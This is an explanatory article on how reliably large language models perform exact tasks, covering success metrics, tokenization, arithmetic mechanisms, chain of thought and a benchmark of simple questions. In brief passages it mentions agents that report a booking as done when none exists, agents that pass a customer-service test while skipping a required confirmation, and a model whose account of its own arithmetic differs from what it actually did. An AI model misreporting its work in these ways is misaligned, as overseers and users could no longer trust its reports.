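# How reliable large language models are at precise tasks

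## What counts as a precise task, and how reliability is measured

A large language model (LLM, or "model" for short) is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text and then train further to follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people now use them for a good deal of ordinary office work. An accounts clerk, for example, might ask a model to write to a customer with an overdue invoice. Most of that job is wording, and hundreds of different letters would be firm without being rude. But the letter also has to give the amount due, £4,817.50, and only that exact figure is acceptable. If it asks for £4,871.50, the customer will either pay the wrong sum or dispute the debt, however well the letter reads.

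Large language models are clearly good at wording. It is less settled how far people can depend on them for figures, or for the many jobs that consist almost entirely of figures, rules and exact edits. Part of the confusion is over what "depend on" means.

### From prompt to answer

The clerk's request is the prompt. Software cuts it into tokens, the units a model reads and writes (often a word or part of a word), and turns each token into numbers. The network inside the model is a complicated mathematical function that transforms one sequence of numbers into another (Quanta Magazine, 2025). It outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The software usually picks one at random, weighted by these probabilities, which is called sampling. It then adds that token to the text and runs the network again to get the next one.

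After writing "£4,", the model might give "817" a probability of 99% and spread the rest over "871", "187" and thousands of other tokens. These numbers are invented, but they show how sampling can occasionally pick a wrong token even when the right one is by far the most likely. Many current models first write reasoning tokens, intermediate text in which they can go over the figure again. The same sampling process produces that text, and no separate step compares the finished letter with the ledger.

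On its own, a model only produces text. To let it do more, developers run it in a loop with tools, such as a calculator, a database or an email program. The model writes a request to use a tool, ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A model in such a loop is called an agent, and the software around it is called the harness. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, says that testing an agent always means testing the harness and the model together.

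The guide also distinguishes an agent's closing message from the state of the world afterwards. An agent can finish with "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation. Whatever decides whether an output is correct is called a verifier, and it can be a person, a test, a program or another model. Programs are fast, cheap and consistent, but they can reject a good answer in an unexpected form. Models handle free text better, but their verdicts vary between runs and somebody has to calibrate them against human judgement. People are slow and expensive. A verifier is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer. A few lines of code that compare the amount due in the letter with the ledger are nearly sound, assuming the ledger is right, but nobody has a sound verifier for tone.

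### Right or not right

A task is precise if even a small deviation from its specification counts as failure. Examples include copying the amount due from an invoice and changing one clause of a contract without altering any other words. In *Are better models better?* (January 2025), the technology analyst Benedict Evans contrasted tasks where the answer is only "right or not right" with drafting and generating ideas, where quality is a spectrum and a reader can spot and fix mistakes.

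Evans's test case was the number of elevator operators in the United States in 1980. The census figure is 21,982. ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, gave a wrong number from memory and a different wrong number when he pointed it to the census. It still failed after he supplied the document and explained where to look. That failure matters less now that GPT-4o is an old model, but Evans's main complaint, that he had no way to tell whether a number was right without doing all the work himself, is still relevant.

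That complaint conflates how exact an answer must be with how hard it is to check. The invoice and census figures must both be exact. The clerk can check the invoice figure in three seconds, but checking the census figure means finding the right page of a long document and the right cell of a table, which was the whole task. Few kinds of work require more exactness than software, yet Evans counts it among the early successes of generative AI, because programmers can usually see or test for mistakes.

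Exactness also doesn't require one fixed wording. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested agents as customer-service staff for an invented shop and airline. In one task a customer, played by another model, wants to return a water bottle and asks about some exchanges. The conversation can take any course, but the agent passes only if the shop's database matches the one correct final state and its replies contain two exact sums, 54.04 and 41.64. The researchers reran the tasks and reworded the instructions until they saw no ambiguity left. They concede that an agent can still pass without doing everything properly. For example, it might process the return without first getting the explicit confirmation that the shop's policy requires, and the database would look the same.

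### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Suppose the clerk's model writes the same invoice letter many times. If it gets the amount right at least sometimes, it is able to do the task. The share of attempts with the right amount is its average accuracy. To be reliable, the model must get the amount right consistently, both across repeated runs and when the clerk words the request differently or moves on to the next customer's invoice. In conversation, people say "the model can do it" to mean any of these.

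Testers have a number for each, at least where repeated runs are concerned. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then pass@1 is simply $p$. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is pass@k, and the chance that all $k$ succeed is pass^k. For independent attempts at the same task, all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k.$$

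If $p$ is 95%, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds (pass@4) is $1 - 0.05^4$, or about 99.999%, while the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is $0.95^4$, or about 81%. With sixteen attempts, the chance that all succeed (pass^16) falls to 44%. The same model therefore looks almost perfect when measured by pass@4, yet is more likely than not to fail at least once in sixteen attempts.

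Whether pass@k or pass^k is the fairer measure depends on whether failed attempts can be discarded. Pass@k comes from code generation, where a programmer can have the model write several programs and use automatic tests to pick one that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for jobs like customer service, where each customer gets one attempt and no one filters out the failures. In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (2026), Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, illustrates the difference with a twenty-sided die. If one face counts as a success, the die succeeds on 5% of rolls, but its pass@100, the chance of at least one success in 100 rolls, is 99.4%. Brooker still accepts pass@k for simple tasks with a reliable evaluator and no human waiting on each attempt.

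In practice nobody knows $p$. A tester runs the task $n$ times, counts $c$ successes, and might be tempted to put $c/n$ straight into the formulas. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the source of the standard pass@k calculation, shows that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k. For pass^k it errs on the generous side. The remedy is to look at every way of choosing $k$ runs from the $n$ and count how many choices qualify:

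$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If a model succeeds in nine of ten runs, 126 of the 210 possible sets of four runs include only successes, so pass^4 is 60%. The shortcut of raising the 90% success rate to the fourth power gives 66%.

Applying $p^k$ to a benchmark average can be misleading, because models with the same average can differ in how consistently they handle each task. Suppose one model always copies the same 95 of 100 invoices correctly and always gets the other five wrong, perhaps because they include a credit note. Its pass@1, pass@4 and pass^4 are all 95%. A second model has a 95% chance of copying each invoice correctly, so its average is the same, but its pass^4 is 81%. The clerk would probably rather work with the first model, since she can learn to do the invoices with credit notes by hand.

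Real models fall between the two. In the 2024 tests by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2%. Newer models' failures also cluster on particular questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of elementary questions by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), the top-scoring model averaged 97.8% on single attempts and 97.5% when all four attempts had to be correct, where $p^k$ would predict 91%.

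Pass^k is best calculated for each task and then averaged. It measures only one part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and treats all four as separate from average success.

### A letter and a payroll

A 95% success rate is probably good enough for the letter. The clerk reads each draft before it goes out and corrects one in twenty, and she still saves most of her time.

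Now give the same model a payroll of 1,000 people and let the payments go out unread. About 50 people get the wrong pay. Nobody knows which 50, and finding them means checking all 1,000 payslips, by which time somebody has more or less done the payroll by hand. Higher accuracy helps more slowly than one might expect. If errors are independent and every payslip is equally hard, the odds are these:

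| Accuracy per payslip | Wrong payslips expected in 1,000 | Chance that all 1,000 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | practically zero |
| 99% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.999% | 0.01 | 99% |

Actual payroll errors would cluster. A model that misreads the overtime rule will underpay everyone who worked overtime, while a month with no overtime might have no errors. Clustering changes the last column, sometimes by a lot, but not the expected number of wrong payslips.

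Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan make the same distinction between helping a person and replacing one in *New Paper* (2026), a plain-language account of their study. They say a tool that helps a person can be less reliable because someone reviews its output. For unattended, high-stakes work, they consider reliability no longer a worry at three to five "nines", meaning 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. At 99.9%, about one person on the payroll would still get the wrong pay each time.

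### Where the exact steps should go

People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what to do with it. Some would give exact work to deterministic software, which always returns the same output for the same input, and use the model only for language. The model would write the clerk's letter with a blank, and a program would fill it in from the ledger.

Evans gave an early version of this view. He decided that his mistake with the census was to use a model "as though it was SQL", a language for querying databases. But he supports the view only cautiously. He thought that models might some day be right 99.99% of the time, in which case it might not matter whether they "understand" anything. He also left open whether predictable software should control the model or the model should direct the software.

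In *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems* (February 2026), Stephen Wolfram writes that LLMs are broad and in many ways human-like, but "not precise", and that they need a general tool for exact computation and exact facts. He proposes his own Wolfram Language, which he sells. His company's software can insert the language's results into the text while the model is writing it. He has been making this argument since January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out.

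Others expect that as models become more capable, they will do exact work reliably on their own, soon making the complex systems built around them, called harnesses, unnecessary. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued something close to this in a June 2025 interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He cited the complicated systems engineers had built to get something like reasoning out of GPT-4o by calling it many times. After OpenAI trained models that reasoned by themselves, those systems in many ways made the results worse. Brown expects today's harnesses to be "washed away by scale" too. He grants that they help for now, but advises developers against spending six months on something they may have to throw out six months later.

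Brown was talking about harnesses and routers that choose which model handles a request, not about calculators. In the same interview he is content for a model playing a game to call a tool that checks whether a move is legal before making it. The claim that models will need no such help goes further than he did. Rabanser and colleagues disagree with that claim but give the best case for it. They say that at high enough accuracy, people may tolerate the few remaining failures, even if they are unpredictable, and that extending the trend in the study's reliability scores in a straight line gives 100% in about three years. They distrust this projection because they expect each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, to be as hard to achieve as the one before.

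A third group treats reliability as a property of the whole system. Xiaofei Zhang's *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) calls it an end-to-end property and "not merely a property of the model". In the paper's running example, a user asks how many accounts were reachable from a certain account during March. The database returns its default page of 100 rows, with a note that the total is 343. An agent that answers "100" has made a silent error, one where the output looks normal and raises no warning. Without the note, no model could have recovered the total from those rows. An answer that was right when the agent saved it may also be wrong by the time it goes into a fraud report, because someone corrected the underlying records on 10 March.

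Zhang proposes that the data system record what each claim depends on, automatically check whatever a program can check, and tell whoever has to act what remains uncertain. Even then, no mechanism inside the database can establish that the query matched what the user meant. For instance, "during March" could refer to when a contact happened or when somebody recorded it.

*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) also treats reliability as a systems engineering problem, because once an agent chooses tools and uses their results in its reasoning, failures come from the interaction as well as from text generation. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) adds that measuring the model's own reliability requires recording its output before other components act on it, since the final outcome reflects those components too. If a program in the clerk's office corrects every wrong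 amount, all the amounts customers see are correct, even though the model gets 95% of them right.

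## How a language model carries out an exact operation

Without a program to correct its amounts, the model has to get them right inside the network. Nearly all current LLMs are transformers, which turn each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and then a set of artificial neurons processes the information at each position. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces the probabilities for one new token.

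A language model is made of general-purpose layers, none of which is built specifically to add or spell. If a model can add, training has adjusted those layers so that they produce the right digits. Researchers have studied the internals of models to see how this works, and what they find depends on the operation.

### Letters inside tokens

For a long time, LLMs could not correctly count the r's in "strawberry". The problem starts with how the text is split up before it reaches the network. Most models use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that most often occurs together, so that frequent strings become single tokens. GPT-4's version splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", and the network receives three ID numbers instead of the letters. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) uses the same example but prints the middle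 token as "raw", which would give the word a fourth r. In its test, GPT-4o failed at a significant rate when counting the r's in 7,790 words.

Models also differ in how they split a word into tokens. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), "antidisestablishmentarianism" is four tokens in one model and nine in another.

Models can still spell, so the letters must be stored somewhere. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, looked for them in four small models. The best, LLaMA3-8B, spelled 94% of single tokens correctly, and the worst spelled 59%. All four did best on the first letter and worse on later ones. The researchers then trained simple classifiers to identify a token's letters from its vector. In three of the models, the classifiers could usually identify the first letter from the vector that enters the first layer, but they were much less accurate on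 the rest. The other letters became readable only in later layers, after a sudden jump in accuracy that came a little before the halfway point in LLaMA3-8B. Models seem to retrieve a word's spelling as a fact about the word, much as they retrieve a country's capital.

According to *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026), models that receive a word as separate characters rebuild the word internally and work with that. Typing a word with its letters apart therefore does not make the network work letter by letter.

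Tokens are only part of the explanation, because counting is hard too. In *CharBench* (2025), accuracy depended more on how often the letter occurred than on how the tokenizer had split the word. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the strawberry failure as lasting "until recently". In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani tested two OpenAI models on a question that shows the improvement. It asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in a surname. The prompt doesn't give the surname, so the model has to work it out from the name of Belgrade's airport. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, answered correctly 20 times out of 20 with no reasoning tokens, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was right 30% of the time.

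### How a model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, does arithmetic. They built a more readable approximation of the network out of "features", units that each respond to something a person can usually name, and traced how the features affect one another. They then tested some of their findings by suppressing or swapping features in the real model.

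Lindsey and colleagues found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for "add something near 57" feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out the last digit. One of its features activates when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. The researchers call this a lookup table, because the model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits. Together, the two paths give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

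An approximate estimate and a memorised last digit can together give an exact result, because the rough path can be off by almost five in either direction without changing the answer. If the estimate came out at 89, though, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be wrong by ten but look normal.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The tracing showed nothing like this school method. Lindsey and colleagues say the mismatch arises because a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do sums through a separate process. A clerk who asks the model how it reached a total may therefore get a correct description of how to add that has little to do with how the model did it.

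The lookup feature for 6 and 9 also turned up in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which it could get by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which shows that the feature affects the answer. The researchers say their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing.

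### Rules of thumb and cleaner algorithms

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarises similar findings by Nikankin and colleagues, who traced arithmetic to collections of neurons that each follow a rule of thumb, rather than to a single coherent algorithm. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) extends the idea to comparing measurements, but its methods cannot rule out exact computation, which may coexist with rules of thumb in the same model.

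Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a simpler method in three mid-sized models, which represent numbers as points on a helix, a curve that rises as it turns. To add, the models appear to rotate one number's position by the amount of the other, like moving the hand of a clock. On a dial numbered 0 to 9, moving 9 places on from 6 lands on 5, the last digit of 15, without a memorised addition table. The two accounts are more similar than they seem, because a helix can represent a number's last digit by rotation and its rough size by height.

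A transformer can also learn a procedure that people can inspect from end to end. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers and worked out the algorithm it had learned. They then transplanted that part of the model into a second one, which used it for subtraction as well as addition. The first model was trained only on addition, whereas a general LLM learns arithmetic along with everything else in its training data and may learn a different procedure.

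In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google gave several models 100 random additions at each length from one to 100 digits. In most errors, the model either shifted a number into the wrong columns or got a carry wrong where a column added up to 9 or 10. These two types accounted for 92% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88% of those by Claude Opus 4.1 and 63% of those by GPT-5.

Close carries are hard because the model writes its answer from left to right. For example, 3,482 + 2,517 is 5,999, but 3,483 + 2,517 is 6,000. The model has to write the first digit, 5 or 6, before it has written anything about the ones column, which determines that digit. A rough estimate isn't precise enough to tell the two answers apart. Bie and colleagues found that errors at different close carries were largely independent, so a model with a 1% error rate at each would get a sum with 15 of them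 right about 86% of the time.

The way a tokenizer splits numbers also affects accuracy. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, and the model did better when a number's length was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter token at the end. Models that split numbers into single digits misaligned them even more often overall. All of these models are now old. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that the newer GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 100% on 500 arithmetic problems without chain of thought, meaning without written steps.

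### Why multiplication gets harder with every digit

In addition, each column of the answer depends on one pair of digits and a carry of at most 1. Multiplication is much more tangled. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0, and let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the digits of the two factors. Missing digits count as zero. The total for column $k$ is then

$$t_k=\left\lfloor\frac{t_{k-1}}{10}\right\rfloor+\sum_{i=0}^{k}a_i\,b_{k-i}.$$

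The first term is the carry from the column to the right (zero for column 0), and the last digit of $t_k$ goes into the answer.

Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 products of digits. Column 3 needs four of them, plus a carry that depends on six more. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers takes 81 products, but the model has the same number of layers for both calculations.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers on four-digit products with only the question and the answer to learn from. Accuracy stayed below 1%. The models learned the digits at the two ends and never got the middle ones, which depend on the most products. A network with six times as many layers did no better. The researchers then took the small network and started it on examples with full working, removing a little of the working at each stage until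 none was left. That model reached 100%. Inside it, the first layer computed products of digit pairs and stored them at earlier positions in the text, and the second layer fetched the ones it needed for each digit of the answer. A different change, training the model to keep track of a running sum, gave 99% without any worked examples, according to the University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication?*

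So a two-layer network can represent the method, but ordinary training doesn't find it. Researchers disagree about how much of the difficulty comes from the way the problem is laid out. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) points out that every step of school multiplication involves two digits and a carry, and argues that the long-range dependency comes from how people present the numbers to the network. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) provide some support in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*. They put a space between the digits, which doesn't change the arithmetic, and accuracy on four-digit products rose from 1% to 89%. However, their models still learned the middle digits last, and nearly all the remaining errors were digits that were off by one, which is what a slightly wrong carry would produce.

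Larger models have raised the limit. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) had models answer without writing out any steps. Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, got 90.6% of four-digit multiplication problems right after seeing ten solved examples.

When allowed to work through the steps, the best models can now handle much longer numbers. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check by sanand0 (2025), found in May 2025 that no model could multiply two nine-digit numbers. In the June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 of their multiplications right, including five attempts at the nine-digit problem. Results on that problem, the hardest, are not fully comparable between the two years, because the 2025 checking program rounded the correct answer.

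### Copying and looking things up

Copying £4,817.50 from an invoice requires no arithmetic. It relies on attention, which works a little like a search. The position where the model is writing produces a query, every earlier position offers a key, and the network scores how well each key matches. If item $i$ has score $s_i$, its share of the attention is

$$w_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

and what comes back is a blend of the items in those proportions. If the right item scores 10 and its only rival scores 4, the right one gets 99.8% of the weight. If the rival scores 9, the share falls to 73%, and over a quarter of what comes back belongs to the wrong item.

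A unique figure is therefore easy to copy, but near-duplicates can cause errors. Suppose the ledger lists £4,817.50 for one customer and £4,871.50 for another. After the model writes "£4,", both rows match, so it has to use something else, such as the customer's name, to tell them apart. Models have many attention units in many layers, so a later one can often resolve an ambiguous match. But if the model still copies from the wrong row, the result is a real figure, which is much harder to spot as an error than an invented one.

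Researchers study such choices with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is Mary. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) includes a harder version with Mary, John and Sam, in which two of them give the drink to the third. All three names appear earlier in the sentence, so the model has to identify the person who isn't giving the drink.

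Chained lookups, where each result is the key to the next, also need depth, because each search must finish before the next can begin. On a test with chains of up to ten lookups and no written steps, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports scores of 63% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for Astra. A model can also miscopy a result that has already been computed. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run short programs to do its additions, some of the remaining errors came from miscopying the program's answer.

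### Counting and locating things in pictures

A typical model cuts an image into small square patches, regardless of what the picture shows, and turns each patch into a vector, much as it does with tokens. One nearby car may cover twenty patches while three distant ones share a single patch. To count the cars, the network has to join some patches together, separate the cars within others, and include each car exactly once. A person would point at the cars one by one, but a model that answers at once has only a fixed number of layers to work with, so its count for a crowded car park is closer to an estimate.

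Giving an object's location is difficult for a related reason: the model has to turn its information about patches into written coordinates, often more finely than the patches themselves. Models have nonetheless become good enough to operate a mouse. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, Raschka had Astra redraw a photograph in a browser version of Paint. In such tasks, the harness sends a new screenshot after an action, so the model has a chance to correct a misplaced stroke, but it has no similar chance to correct its answer when someone asks for a single count.

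### What written steps change

Each token passes once through a limited number of layers, which caps how many dependent steps the network can take before it must output something. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether a route connects two points in a network. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can solve that problem at every size in one pass. *Let Me Think!* (2025) uses the same problem to show that one long chain of reasoning can do as well as a vast number of short ones, because adding more short chains doesn't increase the number of steps taken in sequence.

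Reasoning tokens let a model carry out more steps in sequence than a single pass allows. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) describes a way to train a model to multiply in small written stages. To double 5,847, the model starts from the right. Twice 7 is 14, so it writes 4 and carries 1. Twice 4 is 8, and the carry makes 9. Twice 8 is 16, so it writes 6 and carries 1, and twice 5 plus 1 is 11. The answer is 11,694. Each stage needs only one entry from the times tables and one small addition, which the model can do in a single pass. It writes the result into the text, where attention can retrieve it, and uses all its layers again for the next stage. Writing out "strawberry" letter by letter helps in the same way, by turning the letters into tokens that the model can count.

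This works only if every step is small enough. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reports on a six-layer model that wrote correct single-digit products and put the zeros in the right places, yet scored 0% on long multiplication. The model could add two numbers almost perfectly, but its format required it to add as many as nine at once in the last line, which was too big a step.

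Even a small step can go wrong. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) includes an attempt by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, at 62 × 79. The model correctly wrote 558 and 4,340, then gave their sum as 4,858 instead of 4,898. Once a wrong number is in the text, the model uses it in later steps as readily as a correct one. Many models now go back and check their work, but the check is also generated text and can also fail. Writing out steps also doesn't correct a misread input. If the model misreads the amount on the invoice as £4,871.50, it will add the tax to the wrong amount even if its arithmetic is correct.

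The amount of work models can do without writing out their reasoning has grown quickly. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, accuracy on competition mathematics with no reasoning tokens rose from 39% to 77%. Subramani estimates that Astra can answer questions with four or five dependent steps without writing out the steps, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. One possible reason is a looped design, which sends each token through the same layers more than once. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covered the claim that Astra uses this design, which Raschka considers highly likely but unconfirmed. OpenAI's chief scientist has said only that the depth of computation in the company's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

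The gains are uneven. Without written steps, Astra solved 31% of sudoku puzzles, up from 25%, and 15% of kenken puzzles, which are similar to sudoku but include sums. It failed all 20 attempts at a short cipher. In these tasks, one entry constrains the next, and there are too many entries to work out in a single pass.

### Accuracy without a guarantee

A language model can add correctly by combining rough estimates with memorised digits. For 36 + 59, the estimate only has to fall within five of the true sum, and a well-trained network can do that practically every time. Knowing that a model "only predicts the next token" is therefore not enough to dismiss its arithmetic, because it doesn't establish how often the model makes mistakes.

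A high score doesn't prove that a model carries out an operation exactly either. A model with a true error rate of 0.6% would still have about a 5% chance of getting 500 out of 500 additions right, and at that rate a payroll of 1,000 people would have about six wrong payslips. A larger test would narrow the range of plausible error rates, but only for sums like those in the test. A model's skill can also be limited to part of a problem. The models trained by Bai and colleagues got the outer digits of a product right but the middle ones wrong.

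An ordinary adding program applies the same carrying rule in every column, so an engineer can check untried sums by checking the rule. Quirke and colleagues could attempt a similar check on a neural network because it was small enough to analyze part by part. For a commercial LLM, the closest equivalent so far is a partial explanation of how one model added 36 and 59.

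## How often current models fail at simple exact tasks

Nobody can yet inspect the rule a commercial model uses, so the practical way to measure its error rate is to give it many simple tasks and count the mistakes. Most well-known benchmarks are little help because they are designed to find the hardest problems a model can solve. Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind launched on 24 November 2026, measures whether a model is right every time on questions that most people can answer in about a minute. Google is also offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

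### How the researchers built the exam

The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. In one family, every picture shows words with letters in different colours. One prompt asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, another asks for the colours of all the vowels in a phrase, and the other two are about second letters and second consonants. All four test the same skill with different pictures and wording. A prompt from another family asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Pictures appear in 79 families. The other 57 are text only, with tasks such as reversing a string, adding up money or following a strict formatting instruction.

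Kelly and colleagues began with social media posts showing elementary mistakes by leading models. They wrote new questions of the same kinds and kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The five included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They kept each of the other prompts in a question's family only if at least one model in a slightly larger panel got it wrong.

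A model that scores 92% on the exam won't necessarily fail 8% of a clerk's simple requests, because the researchers left out all the requests that the panel handled without trouble. This selection also makes the panel's own models look worse than they would on a fresh set of questions. The comparison between models in the main results is fairer, because nearly all of them came out after the researchers had finished writing the exam.

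Four people also tried the first question of each family, using pen and paper but no calculator, search engine or AI. The researchers kept a family only if at least three of the four people solved its first question. A quality check then removed 115 of the remaining 251 families for flaws such as ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers, which suggests that simple questions with exactly one right answer are hard to write. On the first questions of the remaining families, individual people were right 90.8% of the time.

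The best models beat that figure on single attempts. The comparison favours people, because the researchers chose questions that models had failed and people had solved. But each person answered each question only once, so nobody knows how often a person would get a whole family of questions right over repeated tries.

Each model answered every prompt six times, without tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers against a reference. Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged about 3% of them as possibly right, so grading mistakes probably explain few of the failures reported below.

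### Sixteen right answers in a row

The exam's main score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it makes four attempts at each of a family's four prompts. Suppose a model makes six attempts at each prompt and gets one of the 24 answers wrong. Only five of the 15 ways to choose four attempts at that prompt avoid the wrong answer, so the family's score falls to a third. A second wrong answer on the same prompt would lower it to a fifteenth.

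The table gives results for eight of the 18 models in the main comparison, each at the highest reasoning setting the researchers tried. The middle column shows what the score would be if every attempt had the same chance of success and errors were independent.

| Model | Single attempts correct | All 16 correct, if errors were independent | All 16 correct, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
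| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7% | 25% | 67.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 6% | 41.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 1% | 25.6% |

If failures were independent, the chance of 16 successes out of 16 would be about 70% for GPT-6.2 Astra ($0.978^{16}$) and about 23% for Claude Opus 5.5 ($0.912^{16}$). Both models did far better because their failures tend to occur together.

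Failures cluster almost entirely on individual prompts. Claude Opus 5.5 got all four attempts right on 87.8% of prompts. If results on the four prompts in a family were independent, it would get $0.878^4$, or 59%, of the families completely right. The measured figure is only slightly higher, at 63.0%, so failing one prompt is a weak sign that a model will fail the others in the family. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failure had failures on just one prompt.

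A model's weak spots are hard to learn and work around when it reads the third letter of each word correctly but fails to identify the second consonant.

Averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall in the main score comes from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, and the other half comes from prompts that it sometimes got right. Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are on prompts it fails consistently. Counting the best of four attempts at each prompt raises its score only from 97.8% to 97.9%. GPT-6 Luna's results vary much more between attempts, and counting the best of four raises its score from 74.8% to 85.4%.

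Different companies' models also tend to fail on the same prompts. In one family of four spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, and 78 of the 108 attempts at it were wrong. The other three prompts had 11 failures in total. Checking an answer with another company's model may therefore catch fewer errors than expected.

Larger models are usually more reliable than smaller ones from the same company, but not always. Gemini 4 Neon beat Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's flagship, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat the larger Claude Opus 5.5. The margins of error are about four to eight points, so small differences in rank don't mean much. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. The models at the bottom are the small, fast ones that a business might well choose for routine work in bulk.

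Reliability is improving quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, which wasn't on either panel, got 54.2% of families completely right. GPT-6 Astra got 83.4%, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra got 92.4%.

### Pictures, text and reasoning effort

The overall scores hide large differences between kinds of task. These are the shares of families that each model got completely right:

| Model | Mathematical and algorithmic | Reasoning and language | Spatial and positional | Vision |
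|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 97.5% | 83.3% | 86.4% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.5% | 83.7% | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 74.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.2% | 79.6% | 55.8% | 51.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.3% | 37.8% | 31.0% | 26.1% |

The first column covers arithmetic, sorting, editing strings and following strict instructions, which are close to what this kind of office work requires. The best models are nearly perfect at these tasks, but most are much worse at counting objects, following arrows and reading text in pictures. GPT-6.2 Astra is the exception, scoring only eight points lower on task families with pictures than on text-only ones. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the difference is about 45 points.

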